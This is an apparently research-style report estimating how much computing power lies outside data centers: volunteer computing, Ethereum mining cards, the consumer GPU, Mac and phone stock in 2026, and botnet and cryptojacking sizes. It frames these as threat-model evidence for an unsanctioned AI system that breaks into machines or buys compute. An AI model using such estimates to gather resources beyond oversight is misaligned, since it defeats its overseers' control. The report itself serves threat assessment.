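A language model split across ten home computers has to pass data through all ten for every token. With an assumed delay of 50 milliseconds between homes, the connections alone would add half a second per token. The same delay would hardly affect a simulation that runs for an hour. Losing a machine also disrupts a language model more. BOINC can wait weeks before it reissues a missing job, but a model missing a tenth of its weights cannot produce any output until another machine has loaded them.

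Training is harder still, because the machines have to combine their updates and then continue from the same new weights. Even the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3 8B are about 30,000 times the size of a SETI@home segment. Training a large model in the ordinary way needs a lot of memory and a lot of communication relative to computation, and Anderson notes that volunteer computing is a poor fit for work that needs either.

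A model small enough to run on one home computer could be distributed in much the same way as a simulation. The server could send thousands of unrelated questions to thousands of machines and reissue any that went unanswered. Checking the answers would be harder, because a language model's output is usually partly random, so two machines that both ran the model correctly may return different text.

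## What did Ethereum mining reveal about the number of graphics cards in private hands?

Folding@home relied on donated computing power, whereas Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, paid for it. Until September 15, 2022, anyone with a suitable graphics card could connect it to the network and earn ether, Ethereum's currency. These miners took in $18 billion in 2021, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022). The network's hash rate, the number of guesses per second that all its machines made, therefore gives a rough count of the cards that owners would run for money. At the peak in May 2022, miners probably had 15 to 20 million cards running, dozens of times as many as Folding@home ever had at once. Together, these cards could do perhaps as much AI arithmetic as half a million H100s.

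### Why Ethereum mining suited graphics cards

Until 2022, Ethereum used a method called proof of work to decide who could add the next batch of transactions, called a block, to its shared ledger. Computers competed to guess a number that met a condition set by the network, and the winner collected a reward. Each guess required a calculation called Ethash. Its designers wanted to keep out ASICs, chips built for a single task, which already dominated Bitcoin mining.

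They did this by making memory the bottleneck. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, every guess reads 64 pieces of a large dataset, each 128 bytes long, and mixes them together. The result of one read determines where the next one goes, as Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel* explains, so a machine cannot fetch all 64 at once. It can, however, work on many guesses at the same time, until its memory cannot deliver data any faster. Since 64 × 128 is 8,192, the limit is:

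hashes per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

Graphics cards have fast memory, and a special-purpose chip has to make the same memory reads. Miners' results fit the formula well. Kryptex's *Overclocking Database*, which collects user-reported speeds, lists a tuned RTX 3070 at 63 million hashes per second (MH/s). The RTX 3060 has a quarter less bandwidth and was also about a quarter slower, at 47 to 48 MH/s, according to a Tom's Hardware guide reposted in Jurnal Singkat's *How to optimize your GPU for Ethereum* (2021).

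The dataset also grew, from 1 GB at the start to 5.2 GB in May 2022, and a card had to hold all of it. Cards with 4 GB dropped out around the end of 2020. Every card in the census at the peak therefore had more than 5 GB of memory, enough to hold Llama 3 8B at 4 bits per weight.

### The peak hash rate

Nobody can measure the hash rate directly. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, explains that the network adjusted the difficulty of the guessing so that a new block appeared about every 13 seconds, however many machines took part. The difficulty is the average number of guesses a block requires, so dividing it by the time between blocks gives the hash rate.

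Ethereum's mining rate peaked at a daily average of 1.127 petahashes (quadrillion hashes) per second on May 13, 2022, according to Etherscan, a site that tracks Ethereum's ledger. Another tracker, CoinWarz, had reported figures 5% to 8% higher than Etherscan's since mid-2019, which would put the peak at about 1.2 petahashes per second.

Some news pages give a figure about a hundred times too high. Tesmanian's *Ethereum Hashrate Hits All-Time High Despite Recent Crypto Market Drop* (2022) and Coinspeaker's *Ethereum (ETH) Hashrate Hits New All-Time High despite Strong Market Correction* both report 127 petahashes for that day, apparently because someone dropped the "1." from 1.127. That rate would have required more than a billion high-end graphics cards, but manufacturers shipped only about 74 million desktop cards in the six quarters before the peak.

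### From hash rate to number of cards

ASICs eventually appeared and supplied some of the hash rate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that most of them were not much more efficient than graphics cards, and that clearly better models arrived only late. The EU Blockchain Observatory's *Ethereum Merge Trend Report* (2023) puts their share at 10%. Subtracting this from the peak leaves 1,014 trillion hashes per second for graphics cards. That equals about 10 million cards at 100 million hashes per second, the speed of a high-end card, or about 17 million at 60 million hashes per second, a good speed for a mid-range card.

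The average card was probably slower than 60 MH/s. In November 2021, 45% of the cards on HiveOS, a program for monitoring mining machines, were made by AMD, and a third of those were RX 580s, an old model that runs at about 29 MH/s. Nvidia had also begun selling cards with limited mining speed, to leave more for gamers. These ran at about half speed, or up to 70% with newer mining software, according to Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)*. A count that assumes these cards ran at full speed is therefore too low.

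Two estimates that account for the mix of hardware put the number of cards close to 20 million. McDonald's benchmarks give a median power draw of 109 watts per card and a typical efficiency of 0.48 MH/s per watt by September 2022, which works out to 52 MH/s per card, or 19 million cards at the peak. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) uses the network's rate on the last day of mining, about 900 TH/s. Reaching that rate would take 9.5 million RTX 3080s, but the article gives 20 million cards as the more likely figure because many were older and slower.

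A much higher count is hard to defend. *Green NFTs* (2022) uses AMD's RX 590 as its representative mining card, and that card's speed of 27 MH/s would imply 37 million cards. But McDonald finds that most recent hardware was nearly twice as efficient as *Green NFTs* assumed.

The number of cards can also be estimated from spending. The consulting firm Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards from the last quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divides this by the average price of a desktop card in 2021, $1,056, and gets 14.2 million cards. That is about a fifth of all desktop cards shipped in the period, or a tenth of all graphics cards if laptops are included. The average price includes cheap cards that miners did not want, so if miners paid more than the average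 per card, they bought fewer than 14.2 million.

The sales figure, which covers purchases over 18 months, is compatible with the hash rate, which covers everything running on one day, including cards bought earlier. At 60 MH/s each, 14.2 million new cards would supply about 850 TH/s. Between 5 and 6 million RX 580s could have supplied the remaining 160 TH/s, for a total of about 20 million cards.

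This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Mark D'Aria, Bitpro's chief executive, later estimated from the hash rate that miners held $10 billion to $20 billion worth of cards, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022). If he reached the $15 billion sales figure in the same way, the two estimates rest partly on the same data. The best-supported range is still 15 to 20 million cards, but the true number could be as low as 10 million or as high as 30 million.

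### Who had the cards

Most of these cards were not in ordinary gaming computers. McDonald examined about 70,000 active machines a day in Nanopool, a group whose members combined their guesses and shared the rewards. Machines with a single card made up about 31% of these machines but supplied only 3% of the hash rate. Machines faster than 350 MH/s, typically with about six cards each, supplied 74%. If the whole network had the same pattern, about half a million cards were in single-card machines at the peak. But Nanopool may not be typical, and some owners used the same name for many machines.

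The Block nevertheless describes most of the network as small-scale and individual miners. The two descriptions can both be true if many people had one or a few purpose-built mining machines at home. Companies had a small share. Hive, a publicly traded Canadian firm, for example, had 6.5 TH/s of Ethereum capacity shortly before mining ended, which was less than 1% of the network.

Ethereum mining mainly showed how many graphics cards people bought and ran once they were paid to, so it provides little evidence of how many gaming computers an unsanctioned AI system could break into and use.

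### What the cards would have been worth for AI

Hash rate doesn't convert directly into AI throughput because the two tasks use different parts of the chip. Ethash needs fast memory and some simple integer operations, while training a model or processing a long prompt needs huge numbers of multiplications. A card can therefore gain a lot of arithmetic speed without mining much faster. AMD's RX 6900 XT has more than twice the arithmetic speed of the older RX 5700 XT, but users reported to Kryptex that it mines at about 67 MH/s, compared with about 56 MH/s for the 5700 XT.

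The conversion requires the number and type of cards. The table below shows how many H100s the peak would equal if every card were the same model, using the manufacturers' ratings for 16-bit arithmetic and 989.5 trillion operations per second for the H100.

| If every card were | Mining speed | Cards needed | 16-bit operations per second, per card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 (high-end) | 100 MH/s | 10 million | 60 trillion | 610,000 H100e |
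| RTX 3070 (mid-range) | 60 MH/s | 17 million | 41 trillion | 690,000 H100e |
| RX 580 (older) | 29 MH/s | 35 million | 6 trillion | 220,000 H100e |

The network's computing power for AI depends more on the age of the cards than on their number. If the network had consisted entirely of RTX 3080s (10 million cards) or RTX 3070s (17 million), it would have provided between 600,000 and 700,000 H100e. The older RX 580 lacks circuits for AI arithmetic, so 35 million of them would have provided about a third as much. If half the hash rate came from cards like the RTX 3070 and half from cards like the RX 580, the total would be about 450,000 H100e. The sales estimate suggests a mix of mostly new cards, which gives about 600,000. Half a million H100e is a reasonable middle figure, but it could be wrong by a factor of two.

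In 2022, miners may have held nearly as much rated speed as the world's AI data centers. Growth rates in Epoch AI's data imply that all the dedicated AI chips sold by the end of that year came to about 640,000 H100e. But the miners' half a million H100e is only 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025, and less than half the computing power of Colossus 2. The mining network was also expensive to run. McDonald estimates that it drew 3.3 gigawatts at its peak, including cooling and grid losses. That is three times the power capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site, for perhaps 60% of the site's computing power.

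The cards compare much better with H100s on memory bandwidth, which can be calculated directly from the hash rate. Each hash reads 8,192 bytes, so at 1,014 TH/s the cards together read about 8.3 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second. An H100 reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the cards matched about 2.5 million H100s, five times the figure for arithmetic. Bandwidth limits how fast a card can generate text for a single user. A card that mined at 60 MH/s reads about 490 GB per second, enough for at most 120 tokens per second from Llama 3 8B at 4 bits per weight.

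However, the bandwidth figure is too generous as an overall measure. A card with 8 GB of memory has little room for the batching that data centers rely on. Larger models would have to be split across several cards, which mining machines handle badly. Mining sends almost no data between cards, so builders saved money on the other parts. McDonald reports that the rest of a dedicated machine might use as little as 20 watts, which is enough for only a weak main processor. Someone who wanted to run large models would probably have had to move the cards into better computers.

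### What happened to the cards after the Merge

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, in which participants earn the right to add blocks by pledging coins instead of computing. The switch, called the Merge, ended all income from mining ether within a day.

Miners could still turn to other coins, but these were much smaller. The hash rate of Ethereum Classic, the most obvious choice, was 5% of Ethereum's, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic hits all-time high hash rate ahead of The Merge* (2022). A coin pays out a limited amount each day, so every card that joins lowers the earnings of the others. Harper and Vera (2022), in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?*, calculated that the three most promising coins could absorb 139 TH/s, or 16% of Ethereum's hash rate at the time, before a miner with average hardware, paying 6 cents per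 kilowatt-hour, earned only enough to cover electricity. All the other coins together could absorb less than 1 TH/s.

At first, more miners moved to Ethereum Classic than the calculation allowed. Its hash rate jumped to over 200 TH/s, which *State of the Network's Q3–2022 Mining Data Special* (Merritt, Waters and colleagues, 2022) equates with about a quarter of Ethereum's hash rate switching over. The true share was probably below a fifth, because Ethereum Classic already had about 45 TH/s. Ethereum Classic's miners earned $5.7 million in the first ten days, while Ethereum's had earned more than $20 million a day. On the day of the Merge, Tom's Hardware found that an RTX 3090's earnings had fallen from $2.80 to $0.65 a day, less than the $0.80 cost of electricity for the card alone.

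Many owners therefore switched their machines off. A month later, only 23% of the former Ethereum miners were still mining anything, according to a count quoted on DSHR's Blog, and the equivalent of another 232,000 RTX 3070s had shut down in the previous week. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, no coin was profitable to mine.

Some cards had already left mining in the months before the switch, as miners sold them second-hand, according to PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful*. Harper's *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* reports that prices for the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60% in the year to August 2022. The end of the chip shortage probably contributed to the fall. Other owners preferred to wait. One miner told The Block that if mining Ethereum Classic was unprofitable, he would pause his machines rather than sell them into a market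 full of other people's cards.

Mining cards could be reused for AI, but it seems that only a small share were. ChainCatcher lists high-performance computing data centers among the options that graphics cards had and ASICs did not, and Harper thought that industrial miners might take this route while small miners sold or scrapped their cards. Nobody appears to have counted how many miners reused their cards this way. The neocloud CoreWeave began as an Ethereum mining company, but it built its AI business mainly on data-center chips bought for the purpose. Miners' buildings, power contracts and experience probably carried over to AI better than their cards did, since a data center has little use for thousands of gaming cards with 8 GB of memory.

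### How far the census can be trusted

The hash rate shows the average number of cards running over the day, so a card that mined for 12 hours counts as half. The number of different cards that took part was therefore higher than this average. Because the hash rate accounts for running time, it is a better guide to usable computing power than Folding@home's device counts.

The census counts only cards whose owners chose to mine. It leaves out gamers who never mined, whether from lack of interest, expensive electricity or dislike of the noise, and all cards with 4 GB or less. More graphics cards therefore existed than it counted, and the number in use today has to come from other data. The census also can't be used to estimate what share of cards an intruder could capture. Miners installed the software themselves, tuned their cards and ran them around the clock, whereas an intruder on a gaming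 computer has to share the card with its owner, who may notice the heat, the fan or slower games. Criminals who mine on hacked machines have mostly chosen other coins, such as Monero, which ordinary processors can mine.

The census is more informative about an unsanctioned system that has money. The owners of millions of cards joined Ethereum mining anonymously, and most needed no reason beyond the payment. Shortly before the Merge, miners were earning over $20 million a day from about 850 TH/s, so a 60 MH/s card brought in about $1.40 a day before electricity. At the RTX 3070's rated speed, that comes to $34 a day per H100e. To use those cards in 2022, a buyer of computing power would have had to pay at least as much as Ethereum mining did. After the Merge, the owners of idle cards might have accepted little more than the cost of their electricity.

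The newest cards that miners bought during the boom are now more than four years old. Many of those that still work are in the computers of gamers who bought them second-hand, so any count of today's consumer hardware already includes them.

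## How much AI-capable hardware do consumers own now?

In late 2026, consumers probably owned devices with a combined rated speed of 17 to 44 million H100e. The world's data-center stock was probably about 50 million, so consumer hardware rivaled it in rated speed. But phones made up about half of the consumer total, and graphics cards with at least 24 GB of memory totaled only about 1 million H100e.

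Nobody counts all these devices. Shipment figures and a large survey exist for graphics cards. For consoles, Apple computers, laptops and phones, the estimates here combine manufacturers' published specifications with rough assumptions about how many devices are still in use.

### Graphics cards in desktops and laptops

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counts the desktop graphics cards that manufacturers ship each quarter. They shipped 18.2 million in the first half of 2024 (TechPowerUp, 2024) and 8.1 million in the third quarter (I-Connect007, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24*, 2024). Shipments rose to 44.8 million in 2025 (eTeknix, *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly*, 2026), and another 35.5 million followed in the first nine months of 2026. If manufacturers shipped about 8 million in the last quarter of 2024, the total is 115 million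 in under three years. Perhaps another 80 million were shipped in the two years before that, which include the end of the mining boom and the slump after it.

This count leaves out the graphics chips in gaming laptops. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 11.25 million chips for desktops and 6.1 million for laptops and compact PCs in the second quarter of 2026, while AMD and Intel shipped almost none for laptops. If manufacturers shipped half as many chips for laptops as for desktops throughout the past five years, they shipped nearly 300 million in total.

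Fewer cards than that are in working home computers. Some are broken or unused, and the shipment count also covers workstations, servers and mining farms, according to TechPowerUp (2021). But many cards older than five years still work. A reasonable range is 150 to 300 million, with 220 million as a middle figure. That is more than ten times the number of cards that mined Ethereum at its peak.

Forecasts from Jon Peddie Research are compatible with this range but have changed a lot. In late 2024 the firm expected 119 million desktop cards to be in use in 2028. A year later its forecast was 152 million for 2029 (Peddie 2025, *Global add-in board market*), and by mid-2026 it was 193 million for 2030 (Peddie 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*).

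### How fast the average card is

Valve, the company behind the online game store Steam, runs a voluntary monthly survey of its users' hardware. Its table for November 2025 lists the share of each graphics card model (Valve, 2025). About 76% of the computers had a separate graphics chip that the table identifies by name. Averaging the models' approximate 16-bit ratings, weighted by share, gives about 36 trillion operations per second, or 0.037 H100e.

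A small group of expensive cards pulls this average up. The nine fastest models, from the RTX 4070 Ti to the RTX 5090, were in 7% of the surveyed computers but accounted for about 28% of the computing power. A typical card was much slower. The RTX 3060, for example, was in 4.2% of the computers and performs about 25 trillion operations per second.

The average has probably risen since then because newer cards have spread. The RTX 5070 rose from 2.1% of surveyed computers in November 2025 to 3.7% a year later, when it was the most common model, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). An average of 40 trillion operations per second is plausible for late 2026. At that speed, 220 million cards would provide 8.9 million H100e.

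But Steam users are not typical computer owners. Cards in office machines and family computers are probably older and slower, so the low estimate assumes only 30 trillion. The survey's monthly figures are also erratic. In February 2026 the RTX 5070's share appeared to jump by 6.55 percentage points to 9.42% (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX 5070 seemingly crushes memory shortages to reign supreme*, 2026). Nine months later its share was less than half that, though owners would not have discarded millions of new cards in that time.

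### Consoles, Macs, laptops and phones

Game consoles have graphics chips much like those in PCs. Sony had sold more than 84 million PlayStation 5s by September 2025 and has probably sold around 100 million by now. Each performs about 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.021 H100e. Microsoft doesn't publish sales of its Xbox Series consoles, but outside estimates are around 30 million, and many of these are the slower Series S. Nintendo's Switch 2 adds perhaps another 30 million weak devices. Consoles normally run only software their manufacturers have approved, so they are harder to put to other uses than PCs.

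Since late 2020, Macs have used Apple's own chips, which have unified memory, a single pool shared by the main processor and the graphics processor. Apple sells 20 to 25 million Macs a year, so 100 to 150 million with these chips are probably in use. Their speed in H100e depends on which circuits are counted. The graphics processor in a basic Mac performs only a few trillion operations per second, while Apple rates the newer M4 chip's neural processor, a low-power circuit for AI arithmetic, at 38 trillion. Other unified-memory computers, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark and PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, are too few to change the total much.

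Most new laptops also have a neural processor. Microsoft introduced the label Copilot+ PC in 2024 for computers with at least 16 GB of memory and a neural processor that performs at least 40 trillion operations per second. Manufacturers usually give this speed for 8-bit numbers, so 40 trillion is 0.02 H100e. PC makers received 61.4 million processors in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026), which suggests some 600 million new PCs since mid-2024. If between 8% and 25% of these met Microsoft's requirements, there are 50 to 150 million Copilot+ PCs.

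Phones are the largest group by far. Apple rated the neural processor in the 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at about 35 trillion operations per second, and expensive Android phones are comparable. People buy about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, most of them slower. If 500 million to 1.2 billion phones in use have a processor this fast, they amount to 9 to 21 million H100e.

### The total on paper

| Devices | In use | H100e per device | Total H100e |
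|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards, including laptop chips | 150–300 million | 0.030–0.045 | 4.5–13.6 million |
| Consoles | 135–175 million | 0.017 | 2.3–3.0 million |
| Macs with Apple chips and similar computers | 100–150 million | 0.005–0.020 | 0.5–3.0 million |
| Copilot+ PCs | 50–150 million | 0.020 | 1–3 million |
| Phones with fast neural processors | 0.5–1.2 billion | 0.018 | 9–21 million |
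| **All** | | | **17–44 million** |

The rated total is between a third and almost nine-tenths of the data-center stock in late 2026. Without phones, it is 8 to 23 million H100e, or roughly a sixth to just under half of that stock. A year earlier, when the data-center stock was 20 million, the consumer and data-center totals were probably about equal.

The range is wide because each low estimate assumes both fewer and slower devices, while each high estimate assumes more and faster ones. These assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a total near 30 million is more likely than either end. The total also includes a little double counting, since a new gaming laptop may appear once for its graphics chip and again for its neural processor.

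An unauthorized user could reach only some fraction of all this hardware.

### How many devices have enough memory

The Steam survey is the best source on graphics memory, but its figures were unreliable for much of 2026. In August 2025, 6.8% of users had a 16 GB card. In July 2026, 36% appeared to have at least 16 GB, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026). Lilly (2026) suggests in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* that the rise may have been an anomaly in the data.

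The likely cause is a correction Valve made earlier in the year. In February it admitted that it had misreported the memory of some cards, and said it would from then on report the graphics processor with the most memory in computers that have several, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards*. Many gaming laptops have a second, weak graphics processor that is built into the main chip and borrows ordinary memory. If Valve counted borrowed memory, a laptop with an 8 GB card and 32 GB of main memory could have appeared in the survey as a 16 GB machine.

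The figures swung back in November 2026, when the share with 16 GB fell by 9.3 percentage points in one month, to 17.1%, and the shares with 8 GB and 12 GB each rose by about 8 points. GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* says that Valve probably changed how it sorts the data. This is more convincing than IT之家's explanation, the rapid spread of new mainstream cards, because owners cannot have replaced so many cards in a month.

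The November 2025 table predates these changes. It lists 8.1% of computers at 16 GB, and the shares of the models that come with 16 GB add up to about the same number. A doubling to 17% within a year would be fast but possible, because many of the cards on sale in 2026 had 16 GB. The table below therefore applies the shares from both surveys to 220 million graphics cards. The other rows use middle estimates of the number of devices, manufacturers' standard configurations, and guesses about how many buyers paid for more memory.

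| Devices | 8 GB or more | 16 GB or more | 24 GB or more | 64 GB or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 150–165 million | 25–45 million | about 6 million | very few |
| Consoles (shared memory) | about 155 million | about 110 million | none | none |
| Macs and similar (unified memory) | about 125 million | 60–90 million | 15–30 million | 2–6 million |
| Copilot+ PCs (shared memory) | about 100 million | about 100 million | 20–40 million | 1–5 million |
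| Phones (shared memory) | most of 850 million | few | very few | none |

Of these devices, only graphics cards have dedicated memory. On the others, a model shares memory with the operating system and open programs, which need several gigabytes. A phone with 8 GB may have only 3 or 4 GB free for a model, and a PlayStation 5 reserves part of its 16 GB for the operating system.

The cards with the most memory are also the fastest, so the memory requirement excludes a smaller share of computing power than of devices. In the November 2025 survey, cards with at least 16 GB were in 11% of computers but accounted for around 30% of the rated speed. That share would be nearly 3 million H100e in late 2026, or more if 16 GB cards have spread as quickly as the latest survey indicates. The 6 million cards with 24 GB or more average about 0.14 H100e each, for a total of roughly 0.9 million H100e, or about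 2% of the data-center stock.

Most AI-capable consumer machines with 64 GB of memory are Macs. They can hold a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, which almost no gaming card can, but they are slow at arithmetic. Four million of them at 0.015 H100e each would total only 60,000 H100e.

Ordinary PCs can also keep a model in main memory and run it on the main processor, though their memory is slow. About 5% of the computers in the November 2025 survey had at least 64 GB of main memory. If the same share holds for all computers with a separate graphics chip, more than 10 million of them have that much memory, at least twice the number of Macs that do.

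### How fast a home machine generates text

Take a model with 14 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each. It occupies 7 GB, so it fits on an RTX 5070, which has 12 GB of memory and reads it at 672 GB per second. Dividing bandwidth by model size, as before, gives the upper limit for a single user:

672 GB per second ÷ 7 GB per token = 96 tokens per second

That is many times faster than a person reads. Actual speeds are lower because the card never quite reaches its rated bandwidth and must also read the stored record of the conversation. The table shows the same calculation for other machines and for a 70-billion-weight model that takes 35 GB.

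| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Limit with a 7 GB model | Limit with a 35 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070, 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 96 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Mac with an M4 Max chip, 64 GB | 546 GB/s | 78 tokens/s | 16 tokens/s |
| PlayStation 5, 16 GB | 448 GB/s | 64 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Copilot+ laptop, 16 GB | about 135 GB/s | 19 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Desktop PC using 64 GB of main memory | about 90 GB/s | 13 tokens/s | 2.6 tokens/s |

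The desktop PC at the bottom of the table would need more than six minutes to write 1,000 tokens with the larger model. That is tiresome in a chat, but a program running unattended could produce about 75,000 tokens in eight hours. Models that use only part of their weights for each token suit such machines better. If a 35 GB model reads only a tenth of its weights per token, the limit on the same PC rises to 26 tokens per second.

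### Why neural processors have high ratings and slow memory

At its rated speed, a Copilot+ laptop can do the arithmetic for one token of the 14-billion-weight model in 0.7 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 52 milliseconds. The neural processor therefore spends almost 99% of the time waiting for memory.

Chip designers accept this imbalance because adding arithmetic circuits is easier than adding memory bandwidth. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is tiny and uses very little power, so thousands fit in a corner of a laptop chip. Faster memory requires more memory chips, more wiring between them and the processor, and more electricity whenever data moves. Graphics cards have the memory chips, wiring and power supply for this, along with large fans. A laptop or phone has to run on a battery and stay cool, so its neural processor shares ordinary low-power memory with the device's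 other processors.

Slow memory matters little for the tasks neural processors were built for, such as blurring the background of a video call or recognizing speech. These tasks use small models, and the processor can keep part of the model in its small on-chip memory and use each weight many times before fetching the next. A language model writing for one user allows almost no such reuse.

Data-center chips have a similar imbalance. An H100 has about 1.7 GB per second of memory bandwidth for every trillion 8-bit operations it can perform per second, while a Copilot+ laptop has about 3.4. But the H100's 80 GB of memory is enough to batch dozens of requests, whereas a laptop normally has one user. An AI system that gave the laptop several tasks at once could use more of its rated speed, but 16 GB leaves little room for them after the model and the operating system. The neural processor is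 more useful for reading a long prompt, because it can then apply each weight to many tokens at once.

Heat also limits phones, which slow down after a few minutes of heavy work because they have no fan. Their owners would notice a hot phone with an empty battery. Phones make up half of the consumer total in H100e but could do much less than half of the useful work.

### Growth and the memory shortage

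In 2026 a worldwide shortage of memory chips pushed up the price of graphics cards, and at first people bought more of them. Shipments reached 12.5 million in the second quarter, the most since early 2022. Peddie believes that people bought early to avoid further price rises. Card shipments in the first nine months were about 8% higher than a year earlier, although I-Connect007 reported that he had expected the PC and graphics card market to shrink by almost 10% over the year.

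The fall may only have come late. Shipments of desktop cards dropped by 9.9% in the third quarter, when they usually grow. AI data centers were taking up memory and other components, and many gamers had bought their cards in the preceding months, according to IT之家's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026). Shipments of data-center graphics boards rose by 29% in the same quarter. Jon Peddie Research now expects sales of desktop cards to fall by 9.1% per year, from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028, though its record suggests treating that forecast with caution.

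The shortage also seems to have slowed the growth of main memory per computer. In November 2025, the share of Steam users with 32 GB of main memory rose by a full percentage point in one month, to 37.0%. A year later it was only 37.4%, and the share with 16 GB, which had been shrinking, had risen slightly. Graphics memory grew over the same year, if the survey is right. The share with 16 GB about doubled and the shares with 8 GB and 12 GB rose slightly, so it was mainly the share with less than 8 GB that fell. The share of cards with 24 GB hardly changed, rising from 2.2% to 2.3%.

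Consumer hardware was growing far more slowly than data centers even before any decline in sales. At the 2026 rate, people buy about 70 million desktop cards and laptop graphics chips a year. If these average 50 trillion operations per second, they add 3.5 million H100e a year, before subtracting discarded cards. Designers of data-center chips sold more than that in the last quarter of 2025 alone. In *Weekly*, chipbriefing quotes a press report forecasting that the number of AI chips in data centers will grow tenfold by the end of 2028, to about 200 million.

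Forecasts for the shortage range from a sharp fall in memory prices in mid-2027 to scarcity until 2030, according to УНІАН's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026). If the shortage lasts, people will probably keep their current machines longer. The number of cards in use might then stay fairly steady for several years, but more of them would be old and few would have 24 GB or more.

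## How much computing power have botnets and cryptojackers taken?

Criminals have taken over millions of other people's computers since at least 2008, so the history of botnets gives some idea of what an intruder can get. The largest botnets probably held around 1% of the world's PCs. Recent ones consist mainly of TV boxes, cameras and routers, which have useful internet connections but can do almost no AI work. Cryptojacking is better evidence of stolen computing power because cryptojackers want the processors themselves. They probably hold between 25 and 600 H100e worldwide, about as much as one small cluster of data-center chips.

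### The largest botnets on record

Operators have used botnets to send spam, steal passwords, rent out victims' internet connections and carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic until they fail. Most of these uses work as well on slow machines as on fast ones.

Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, is still among the largest botnets. In January 2009, the security company F-Secure estimated that it had infected nearly 9 million PCs, by adding up counts in the worm's messages of how many other machines each copy had infected. Other estimates went as high as 15 million. Dutch police, who seized the BredoLab botnet's servers in October 2010, said it had infected 30 million PCs, but this was a running total since mid-2009 and included machines that their owners had since cleaned.

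Mirai spread in 2016 to cameras, routers and video recorders. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated in 2017 that it had 600,000 devices at its peak. They monitored a block of unused internet addresses for the traffic that infected devices sent when searching for others to infect. The operator of 911 S5 sold access to home PCs' internet connections from 2014 to 2022, and the U.S. Justice Department linked the service to 19 million internet addresses.

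Many newer botnets use cheap Android boxes for streaming television, some of which are sold with malware already installed. Google told an American court in 2025 that one such network had grown from 74,000 devices in 2023 to over 10 million, according to Jacobs in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*. Jacobs also reports Nokia's estimate that ResHydra, a botnet used for fraud, contains tens of millions of machines, but does not say how they were counted. The Chinese research group XLab put another network at 1.6 million TVs in *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet* (Acey9, Turing and colleagues, 2025).

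The Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024, and its operators used it in October 2025 to start Kimwolf, which spread to devices inside home networks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, together included more than three million devices.

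| Botnet | Period | Devices | Reported size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | from 2008 | Windows PCs | 9–15 million | estimated infections |
| BredoLab | 2009–2010 | Windows PCs | 30 million | all infections over about 15 months |
| Mirai | 2016 | cameras, routers, video recorders | 600,000 | devices active at the peak |
| 911 S5 | 2014–2022 | Windows PCs | 19 million | internet addresses over eight years |
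| Network reported by Google | 2023–2025 | Android TV devices | over 10 million | infected devices |
| Vo1d | 2025 | Android TVs | 1.6 million | XLab's count |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | mostly video recorders, cameras and routers | over 3 million | infected devices |

### Why counts of addresses are too high

An internet address identifies a connection rather than a machine. Internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so a count of addresses can include one infected PC several times within a week. It can also count several infected machines as one, because machines that share a connection all appear under the same address.

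In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues describe taking control of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, for ten days. This gave them a rare chance to compare a count of IP addresses with a count of infected machines. Each machine sent an identifier that stayed the same when its address changed, so they could count the machines directly. They found just over 180,000 machines behind 1.2 million addresses, or nearly seven addresses per machine.

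Kimwolf also appears to have had far more IP addresses than devices. The security firm Synthient saw about 12 million addresses per week, according to The Hacker News (2026), while estimates of the number of devices were only a little over 2 million. At the same ratio of about six addresses per device, 911 S5's 19 million addresses would correspond to about 3 million PCs. The average PC probably used more than six addresses over eight years, so the true number may have been lower.

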